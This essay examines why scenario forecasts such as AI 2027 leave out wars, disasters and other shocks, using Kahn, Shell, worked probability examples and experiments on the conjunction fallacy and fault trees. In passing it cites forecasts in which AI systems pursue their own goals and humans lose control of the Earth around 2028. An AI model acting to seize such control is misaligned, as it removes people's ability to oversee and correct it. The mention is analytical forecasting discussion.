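# Unforeseen failures and supply-chain collapse: what scenario forecasts leave out

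## What scenario forecasts are and what they leave out

A scenario forecast describes the future as a sequence of events, each following from the last. Military strategists and oil companies wrote such forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s, governments write them now, and in the past few years researchers have written several about artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters have long admitted that their scenarios include few of the wars, shortages, accidents and technical faults that repeatedly change the course of real events. How serious this weakness is depends on the kind of forecast and the kind of event left out.

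A probability forecast gives a number for a question with a definite answer, such as a 10% chance (an illustrative figure) that a factory stops work for a month before 2030. The number is supposed to cover every way the stoppage could happen, including ways the forecaster never thought of, but it doesn't explain how the stoppage would come about. A single scenario forecast describes one way it could happen. Its author names events, dates them and connects them through a main causal narrative, the one chain of causes that drives the story. A set of contrasting scenarios describes a few such ways, often without saying which is most likely.

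### From one story to several

Herman Kahn was an American military strategist and futurist. Some writers call him a "father of scenario analysis", as Muehlhauser (2016) noted in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. At the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, he and Anthony Wiener developed an explicit method for constructing a single scenario. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) listed thirteen long-term trends that they expected to continue, including urbanisation, population growth and a rising capacity for mass destruction. They grouped significant events since 1900 into thirty-three-year intervals to see which combinations were new, and projected measurable quantities such as population, national product and military strength. They then used the extrapolations that best fitted current expectations to make a "surprise-free" projection, "one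 that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility".

That definition compares one possible future with others, and the least surprising of thousands may still be very unlikely. Kahn and Wiener therefore described a "standard world" consistent with the projection and then several "canonical variations" on it. The Hudson Institute kept up the practice. Its *Hudson Standard World #1*, the first of ten alternative projections for 1975–2000, was a "largely business-as-usual" baseline, but the commentary still included a section on important surprises and turning points.

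The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell developed the idea differently. From 1965 it used a planning system that looked six years ahead and, in effect, assumed more of the same. Longer-range studies then suggested that the oil market would turn in favour of the producing countries, and in 1971 Shell began to experiment with scenarios. Pierre Wack, who knew Kahn's work, built up the method there with Edward Newland and described it in Wack (1985), *Scenarios*. One of Shell's first four scenarios was a surprise-free scenario taken almost whole from the old planning system. Wack thought that such a scenario "rarely comes to pass", but he included it because managers would reject a set of scenarios in which they could not recognise their own outlook.

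The 1972 scenarios fell into two families. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. In the other, Wack's team assumed that enough oil would somehow be available and worked out what else would then have to be true. They nicknamed one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Producing countries would have to pump out their reserves to suit their customers. And because no spare production capacity would remain, there could be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand. Wack's team thus treated a future without shocks as a miracle, though this looks like a cautious assumption when a planner leaves it unstated.

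The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, so Shell's planners were right about the kind of event but wrong about the date. Wack was describing his own team's work, and it would take experiments, not one celebrated case, to settle whether scenario methods improve judgement in general. He also acknowledged that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 presentations. He came to see his real task as changing how managers pictured the world. A retrospective in Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise concluded that the Shell tradition "has never really been about predicting the future".

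The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that are both highly important to the future of AI and highly uncertain: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each is an axis between two plausible extremes for 2030, and a scenario combines positions on all the axes. The first edition, which the office developed in 2023, had five axes with two ends each, giving 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses a five-point scale on each axis and again has five scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption is modest, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive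 tasks.

The office does not estimate how likely the five stories are and offers them as material for testing policies. One of them, "Open Frontier", includes a large shock in which geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains, computing power runs short and AI progress slows after 2028. A set of scenarios can include such an event because none of them has to be the most likely future. But a failure that has no bearing on any of the six axes will probably be missing from all five stories, and the office acknowledges that they may all omit some relevant points. Wack had a different complaint about combining uncertainties. He had built four scenarios from two uncertainties for Shell in France, and found that combining the obvious ones gave managers little help with their decisions.

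### AI 2027

The single story returned to prominence in April 2025 with AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote its content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, AI systems take over more and more of the work of AI research, improve faster as a result, and overtake humans at every cognitive task during 2027, while the United States and China race for the lead. One ending is catastrophic and the other is more hopeful. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, and when they reached an ending they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies.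 Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Filan, Lifland said more precisely that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible while keeping its level of detail. He said a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but would have given readers fewer specific hypotheses to dispute.

The authors do not expect events to follow the scenario exactly. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario is "extremely small". On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team calls April 2027 the last period in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

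### Likely years, hazards and black swans

The title of *AI 2027* has caused a misunderstanding that the difference between mode, median and mean clears up. The mode of a distribution is its single most likely value. The median is the value with half the probability on either side. The mean is the average, with each value weighted by its probability. In an invented example, a forecaster has ten equally likely guesses for the year of some breakthrough: 2027 three times, then 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2045 and 2060. The mode is 2027, the median is 2030, and the mean is a little past 2034. Even the most likely year has only a 30% chance of being right. If the forecaster then changes 2060 to 2090 to allow for a rare disaster that could delay the breakthrough by decades, the mean moves three years later, but the mode and median stay the same.

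In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to its scenario saying that 2027 had been its authors' mode, or single most likely year, when it was published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Forecasters can therefore honestly set a story in their modal year and still leave out most of the delays they think possible.

An outside shock is an event that changes the course of a scenario's main causal narrative but has a cause outside it. The definition doesn't depend on how much damage the event does. In the mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, members of the Chinese Communist Party discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, the source of the leading AI chips, to cancel the West's advantage in computing power. A blockade for that reason would be part of the narrative, since the AI race would have caused it. An earthquake that stopped the chip factories for just as long would be an outside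 shock, and so would a blockade over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Forecasters express the risk of such an event as a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a small hazard rate adds up to a large probability over a long period. The speaker who introduced Kahn's broadcast lecture *The Year 2000* credited him with pointing out that a 1 in 50 chance of nuclear war becomes a 50% chance by the end of the century. If Kahn meant 1 in 50 per year, this is about right, because at a constant 2% a year the chance of at least one war in thirty-three years is 1 − 0.98³³, or 49%.

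"Black swan" is the most popular term in this area and the most loosely used. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb set three conditions for such an event in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After the fact, people construct explanations that make it look predictable.

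Because people have different expectations, the same event can be a black swan for one person and not for another. Taleb's example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He adds that surprise was part of the cause, because the authorities would have locked the cockpit doors if they had taken the possibility seriously the day before. The 1973 oil shock also surprised some people and not others, though no attacker was keeping it secret. It came close to meeting all three conditions for a company that had planned on steady growth in cheap oil, but it failed the first for Wack's team, who had anticipated it by considering the producers' reserves and their limited ability to spend more revenue. A forecaster therefore cannot list his own black swans. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would have an enormous effect, but it would not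 be a black swan for anyone who had already written it down as a possibility.

### Three kinds of omission

A scenario can leave out events that its authors know could happen. The clearest example in *AI 2027* is an invasion of Taiwan. Taiwan is sometimes invaded in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, and a few games have ended in a third world war, but Lifland's retelling of the published plot, from 2025 to 2030, includes no invasion. The method tends to exclude such events. Lifland explained to Filan that if there is a 3% chance each month of something "super crazy", an author who always picks the likelier option will write "nothing happened" every month, and the finished story will be too calm. He thought the team had probably not corrected for this enough, but he also recognized that every improbable event in the text gives critics something to mock.

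A forecast can also leave out a known risk because of how its scenarios are built. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, CFG began with a list of 25 factors that might shape the course of AI, including a disruption of chip supplies through Taiwan and a global economic crisis. CFG left both out of the nine core factors it used to build its scenarios because it classed them as "upstream" causes that act through other things. In the same list, it noted that the Taiwan disruption could significantly hinder the growth of computing power.

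Other events are expected to happen, and only their place or date is uncertain. Wack's example was a roof in the Philippines, where the weather is usually balmy but typhoons are frequent enough that a builder needs to wonder only when one will test the roof. He wrote that oil executives regard accidents, including political ones, in the same way. Such events are hard to fit into a story because the author has to place a particular storm on a particular day. With no grounds for choosing the day, the author leaves the storm out, even when a decade without storms would be very unlikely.

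There are also failures that nobody has conceived of. People in the Old World who had seen only white swans had no reason to list a black one. Examples always come from the past, because once someone can name a failure, it no longer belongs in this category. Kokotajlo gave Sun an example from one of the team's war games, in which a player proposed that very capable AI systems could design lie detectors that work. The team had not been thinking about this at all. In the game, the lie detectors made treaties between rival states easier to verify, but they also set off a coup and a countercoup once the president began testing his own officials for loyalty. Until that afternoon, this had been an unlisted risk, meaning a way for things to go wrong that is not on the forecaster's list.

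Fixing one of these gaps may not fix the others. Lifland's proposal to sample more of the improbable events would put an invasion of Taiwan into some versions of the story, but an author can sample only from events that someone has already thought of. More games and more outside critics make the list longer, but that doesn't help if the author then removes every event that is individually unlikely. CFG, for example, had the Taiwan disruption on its list from the start. Picking a random date for the typhoon puts a storm in the story but doesn't help the builder, who needs a roof that will hold in any month.

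He can build one because he knows roughly how hard a typhoon blows. When the form of the failure is unknown, that kind of preparation can miss it altogether. Taleb cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War along the route of the previous German invasion. The next German army went around them. Taleb advises worrying less about improving predictions and more about whether a plan can survive wrong ones. Shell and the rest of the oil industry once had this kind of protection without planning it. Wack recalled that before the squeeze of the 1970s, extra oil had always been available when a minor crisis broke out, and it worked equally well whatever the crisis was.

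## Why the most likely story contains too few surprises

A 3% monthly chance of a drastic event, the example Lifland used on Filan's podcast AXRP in August 2026, adds up over the length of a story. *AI 2027* covers 33 months, from April 2025 to December 2027. At that rate, the chance of no drastic event in the whole period is 0.97³³, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The quiet history is still more likely than any other single history. A history with one event in a particular month, say June 2026, and none in the other 32 has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97³², or 1.1%. The quiet history is thirty-two times as likely. But there are 33 histories with exactly one event, one for each month, and their combined probability is 37.4%, slightly more than the quiet history's 36.6%. Histories with two or more events make up the remaining 26%. An author who wants the most likely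 sequence therefore has to write the quiet one, even though the expected number of drastic events is about one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did a similar calculation for five kinds of disaster that each happen once a century on average. The chance of at least one in twenty years is again about 63%. The two answers match because the expected number of events is one in both cases, which makes the chance of none about 37%.

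### What the missing events do to the date

Suppose the AI breakthrough in the story would arrive after exactly 33 months in a world without shocks, and each drastic event delays it by six months on average. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, half of them last less than about four months, and roughly one in seven lasts more than a year.

The most likely arrival time is still 33 months. There is a 36.6% chance that no event occurs and the breakthrough comes on time, and the other 63.4% is spread over all the later dates. Even the next month gets only about 6%.

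The median is the date by which half the probability has accumulated. The quiet history accounts for 36.6% at month 33, so short delays have to account for another 13.4%. After one event, the chance that the delay is shorter than d months is 1 − e^(−d/6). After two events, the chance that the two delays total less than d months is 1 − e^(−d/6)(1 + d/6). The forecaster weights these by the chances of one event (37.4%) and two events (18.5%), and adds a very small amount for three or more. The total reaches 13.4% when d is about 2.4, which puts the median at a little over 35 months.

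The expected number of events in the first 33 months is 33 × 0.03 = 0.99. Each causes an average delay of six months, so the mean delay is 5.9 months and the mean arrival time is about 39 months. If more events can occur during the delays themselves, the mean arrival time rises to about 40 months.

On these numbers, leaving out the shocks makes the story wrong about what happens along the way in nearly two cases out of three, but moves the median date by only about two months. The larger error is that the story ignores an 18% chance that the total delay exceeds a year.

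### Harms's critique and the planning fallacy

Max Harms criticised the scenario on these grounds in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was giving his own views rather than the institute's. Harms takes rapid progress seriously, and in his own most likely timeline, humans lose control of the Earth mostly in 2028.

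He objects that the most likely story is not the median one. By his account, the AI Futures team built its scenario by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Chip tariffs, terrorist attacks, wars between neighbours, chief executives who turn out to be criminals and badly designed laws are each improbable, but some of them will happen, so he called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He put loss of control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story and around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. He also pointed to the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where predicted dates for general AI peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median of 2031.

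Harms is right that mode and median differ, but shocks like those in the worked example explain very little of a three-year gap. To move the median even to the middle of 2030, events that frequent would each have to cause a delay of more than six years. Most of the gap must come from doubt about how hard the technical work will be. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog gives one reason why this doubt allows for much later dates but not for equally early ones. Growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows over time, so if the breakthrough doesn't come soon, its possible dates spread over many later years.

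Harms also thought that the step-by-step method leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take by picturing it going to plan. He compared the scenario with building software or a bike shed. In a hypothetical project, twelve tasks are done one after another, and each takes one month with 80% probability or three months with 20%. A planner who assumes the most likely duration for every task promises to finish in twelve months, and has only a 7% chance of being right. The most likely total is sixteen months, which is also the median, so adding up the most likely durations gives too early a date even if no disaster occurs.

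It is less clear that *AI 2027* got its date this way. Lifland told Filan that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median moved later before publication, but moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. Scott Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A month-by-month story is harder to revise than a number in a spreadsheet because changing the date means rewriting much of the text.

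### Surprises that speed things up

Harms allowed that some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, would speed up progress. But he argued that they couldn't speed it up as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down.

If a breakthrough is due in 33 months, good news can bring it forward by at most 33 months, whereas a catastrophe can delay it for decades. But the median depends much more on how often each kind of surprise occurs than on the size of the worst one. Suppose the forecaster keeps the illustrative delays and adds a 6% chance each month of a helpful surprise that saves two months. The average history then has one delay, which adds about six months, and two helpful surprises, which together save about four. The mean arrival is 35 months, two months late, but the median falls back to roughly 33 months because the frequent small gains make the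 breakthrough arrive early in about half of the histories.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, offers a small test. Alexander judged it very accurate and listed its errors. The post predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Both dated errors were events that came earlier than predicted, although Alexander chose the examples himself and was introducing a colleague's new work.

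In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points instead to delays. He recalls promises in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and promises in 2023 that AI models would stop making up facts within months. He thinks it inexcusable for forecasters to ignore this history. His examples are as selective as Alexander's, and neither list can show whether surprises usually delay progress or speed it up.

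The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast for the "automated coder" both earlier and later. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The scenario has AI automating coding in early 2027, but by the beginning of 2026 the team expected this to happen later. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Guardian, gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. This was ordinary slippage, with no outside shock involved. Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk management, explained that many people had lengthened their forecasts as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

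Then the forecasts shortened. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of their evidence came from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell to four months and Lifland's to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also expected an automated coder to need 80% reliability on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again in its next quarterly update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz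 reported another shortening after a later METR report. He agreed with the direction but worried that some people were overreacting.

A shift of about a year and a half within three months is three times the average delay in the worked example, so good surprises can be large. But part of the shift came from better measurements and a lower bar, which corrected the forecast without making AI progress faster. The limit that makes Harms right about the extremes is also getting closer. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was a little over two years away, so further good news could bring it forward by at most that much. Even after the revision, he and Lifland expected the automated coder later than *AI 2027* did. In the same update, they estimated that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, a pace that would produce the automated coder in 2028.

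The date could also move by years for reasons other than outside shocks. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change when something happens. He advises against any plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 or on their happening later. He also expects timelines to lengthen if companies or governments agree to slow AI development, which would not be an outside shock if fear of AI led to the agreement.

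### Does a long chain make the whole forecast negligible?

Marcus objects more broadly that the scenario is a series of long shots, each depending on the ones before. He gives each of eight conditions a 5% chance and treats them as statistically independent, which he considers generous. The probability that all eight occur is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of at most 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers for the last two would have implied at most a 25% chance of nomination, but the probability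 on prediction markets was 75%.

Yudkowsky finds several faults in such calculations. Each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded, and people rarely adjust enough when they only imagine those successes. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed. The result may also have more than one route to it. Trump gathered enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage. Finally, people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list of stages makes almost any result look unlikely. Even at 90% each, ten stages have a combined probability of only 35%.

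Marcus's own numbers show how much the first fault, assuming independence, matters. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that AI research turns out to be easy. If it does, each of his eight conditions has a 90% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has about a 0.5% chance. Each condition on its own still has a 5% chance. But the chance of all eight is now about 2%, hundreds of millions of times higher than his answer, because a shared cause makes them likely to be met together. The 2% is only illustrative, but the example shows that his tiny number came more from assuming independence than from pessimism about each step.

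Yudkowsky thinks that nobody should use the method at all, and he singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving a frozen body as an egregious case. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could see no significant alternative route. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that his first attempt had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to 75%. Still, he argued that listing the steps protects people against the planning fallacy by making them think about what has to be done. He noted that businesses often predict sales fairly well by estimating how many customers will get through each stage of a purchase. He also asked for more cases, since Silver's forecast and his own could not settle whether the method usually helps.

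Allyn-Feuer and Sanders built a more careful chain of probabilities than Marcus did. To estimate the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, they multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%. The steps that concern technology and production come to about 1% on their own. They put the chance of derailment by war, pandemic, regulation and similar events at 62%, which reduces that 1% to 0.4%. Outside shocks therefore account for only a small part of their pessimism, and a critic who wants to overturn the result has to dispute the technical steps.

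The two authors anticipated the objections about conditioning and parallel routes, but people still dispute whether every step is necessary. Very efficient algorithms, for example, could make up for expensive chips. It also matters whether a shock prevents the outcome or only postpones it. A war that delays the technology by two years makes it miss a 2043 deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last two years before that deadline.

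Marcus's multiplication shows that nobody should expect the story to come true in every detail, but Kokotajlo had already called that chance extremely small. Marcus makes a better point when he writes that a single late step delays everything after it. That supports a later date, and he admits that he can't rule out general AI within ten years.

The dispute also bears on Lifland's example, because 33 quiet months are a chain too. Multiplying 0.97 by itself 33 times assumes that each month's risk is independent of the last. A forecaster might instead think the world is equally likely to be stable, with no chance of a drastic event, or tense, with a 6% chance every month. Seen from the start, each month still has a 3% chance, but the chance of at least one event in 33 months falls from 63% to about 44%. Long lists of possible disasters need the same caution. Five independent disasters with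 a 20% chance each produce a 67% chance of at least one, but the forecaster may have chosen 20% only because they were reluctant to say 2%.

### Lifland's dilemma

Even with a probability of 44%, a story with no drastic events is a poor guide to how turbulent the period will be. But an author who adds a drastic event has to say what it is and when it happens. In the original example, a story with one event in a chosen month has a probability of 1.1%, and if there are ten equally likely kinds of event, the chance of the right kind in the right month is about 0.1%. Adding the event makes the story's level of turbulence more realistic but introduces a detail that is almost certainly false. Readers may not discount that detail enough, since experiments have found that people often judge a more detailed story to be more probable, even though the added detail makes it less probable.

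Lifland and his co-authors were willing to include unlikely details elsewhere in the story. They made themselves choose one specific set of goals for the AIs, although he recalled that they had thought those goals perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The plot depended on the AIs having some goals, but not on an event such as an earthquake.

Harms included a shock in his own version of events. He thought it decently likely that Taiwan would at least be under blockade by August 2027, and he expected the disruption to chip supplies to help delay the next generation of AI. But he also expected AI systems to find ways around the shortage, and he predicted overall progress only slightly slower than in *AI 2027*. A forecaster who writes a crisis into a story therefore still has to estimate how much delay it would cause, and can adjust the date for such delays without choosing a crisis to describe.

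Harms predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast because some unlikely event had happened. He knew of no way to prevent this, but he wished *AI 2027* had warned of it more visibly than in a few places such as a footnote.

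## What experiments show about stories, lists and overlooked risks

In experiments, adding an event to a prediction often makes it more believable, as long as the event seems to explain what comes next. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this even among professional forecasters. Lifland, by contrast, worried that every improbable event in a scenario gives critics something to mock.

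### A cause makes an outcome seem likelier

In July 1982, the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

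The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average when estimates range from hundredths of a percent to tens of percent. Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

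The same thing happened when the added event was a natural disaster. One group of students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2%. Another group put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. The effect was smaller when the forecasters in Istanbul were asked about oil. They gave a 0.22% chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption and a 0.36% chance of that fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already has high prices in mind. In experiments about crimes, they found that adding a motive made an act seem likelier when the motive was plausible but not obvious. Inventive scenario authors supply causes that readers would not have thought of, so they may win more undeserved belief than dull authors do.

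No one in Istanbul saw both statements, which rules out one explanation based on wording. Someone who reads both may take "a suspension of relations" to mean a suspension without an invasion, and then it isn't a mistake to give the other statement a higher number. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, the group that judged the suspension alone could not have read it as excluding an invasion, because no one had mentioned an invasion to them.

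Comparing separate groups can show that similar groups gave inconsistent average estimates, but not that any one forecaster held contradictory views. Tversky and Kahneman therefore also ran tests in which the same person judged both statements. The best known concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the researchers changed the plain statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Doctors made the same error about patients' symptoms. Of 62 doctors asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

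A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post suggested a different explanation of the Istanbul result: people read "and" as "if". The chance of a diplomatic break if the Soviet Union invades Poland might well be 25%. That would be a sensible estimate of a conditional probability, the chance of one event given another, but the question asked for the chance of both. Only a minority would have to misread the question to produce this result. If a little under a quarter of the second group had answered 25%, and the rest had matched the first group's average, the geometric mean would have been about 0.47%.

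Tversky and Kahneman thought that people did something similar, though not deliberately. They proposed that people find it more natural to judge the chance of an effect given its cause than the chance of both, and then anchor on this higher number, which makes their answer too high. They also tested for misreading with a question about the tennis champion Björn Borg. Of 93 people, 72% thought that if Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The researchers then showed 56 other students possible sequences of sets and asked which fitted each description. Almost all of them read "but" as requiring both things to happen, so misreading probably doesn't explain the tennis result. It could still explain part of the Polish one, since an invasion is a reason to break off diplomatic relations, but losing a set is not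 a reason for winning a match.

Under either explanation, readers of a long scenario may overestimate its probability. By the last chapter of *AI 2027*, a reader has been asked to accept more than two years of earlier events. The next step may be quite likely given those events, but a reader who applies that judgement to the whole story will give it far too much probability. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. People who do so tend to overrate the chance that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps, compared with an equally probable failure that could come about in many unlikely ways, none of which makes as good a story.

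Asking people to count can help. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited a version by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that asked how many people out of a stated number fitted each description, and only 13% of participants made the error. Asking for percentages alone is not enough. In a question about a health survey, 65% of Tversky and Kahneman's students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. A forecaster could try counting for a one-off event by imagining 1,000 ways the next year could go, counting those with a diplomatic break, and then asking how many of these also include an invasion.

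### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents. Like scenario authors, they can overlook a possible failure, and a branch that nobody draws gets no estimate of its own. For *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches, using an event familiar to most drivers, a car that fails to start.

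One group of students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. All the students had to say how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reprinted the average answers, given here as percentages:

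| Cause of failure | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
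| Consistent answer for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The last row shows what would have happened if the students had moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". When the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed, that category should have risen by 39 percentage points from its original 7.8. It rose by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of the missing amount. When the other three branches were removed instead, it rose by a little over a quarter of the missing amount, and in both cases the students assigned the rest to the causes still listed.

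The 46.8% figure comes from the judgements of students who saw the full tree, not from data on cars. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on the list, but not which answers are closest to the truth. Slovic and colleagues also reported a follow-up in which people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. This is more worrying for a forecaster, because leaving out causes can lower the estimate of the total risk as well as change how people divide it up.

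When the researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, the mechanics did better than the students but still underestimated the missing causes. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree put 6% of failures under "all other problems". Another 16 saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and put 21.5% there when they should have put 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics accounted for about two-fifths of the missing failures and the students only a sixth, though the difference is uncertain with such small groups. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported the same pattern, in which people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust completely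 for what was missing.

Part of the reason may be that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share and then adjust too little. With four categories, an equal share is 25%, and adjusting from there towards the consistent answer would have given a figure above 25%. But all three groups with shortened trees put less than 25% under "all other problems". They seem to have treated this category as less important than an ordinary named one.

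In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons why people underestimate causes that are missing from a list: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily, and they may not think of an ignition fault when the word "ignition" is missing. A list is ambiguous if people can't tell where a fault belongs and so count it under one of the branches shown. If people find the list credible, they may assume it includes the important causes.

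These reasons call for different remedies. Prompting people to think of more causes would help with availability, and defining the branches more clearly would help with ambiguity. If the problem is credibility, forecasters may need to tell readers which risks the list leaves out and why. None of these remedies would reveal a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Too many stories

Imagining more futures may not solve the problem of overlooked risks. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts and found that "foxes", who were open-minded and drew on many ideas, were generally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who relied on one large theory. He also tried out the exercises that scenario consultants use, in which people imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about the forces that could lead to each.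 Econlib (2006) called the chapter on these exercises a fascinating exception to the book's main finding.

In Tetlock's exercises, experts who imagined many outcomes gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which can't be right when only one of the outcomes can happen. CXO Advisory's review of Tetlock's book described this as the danger of open-mindedness, because an open-minded person can find a good reason to believe in each alternative and forget that believing more in one means believing less in another.

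Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a month-long stoppage in the supply of AI chips before 2030, and 70% to no stoppage. She then writes four stories about how the first stoppage might begin: a blockade, an earthquake, an export ban and a factory fire. The blockade and the earthquake each seem 15% likely, and the ban and the fire 10% each. The four add up to 50%, but she still gives a 70% chance to no stoppage, so her total is 120%. She can divide everything by 1.2, which gives about 42% for a stoppage and 58% for none.

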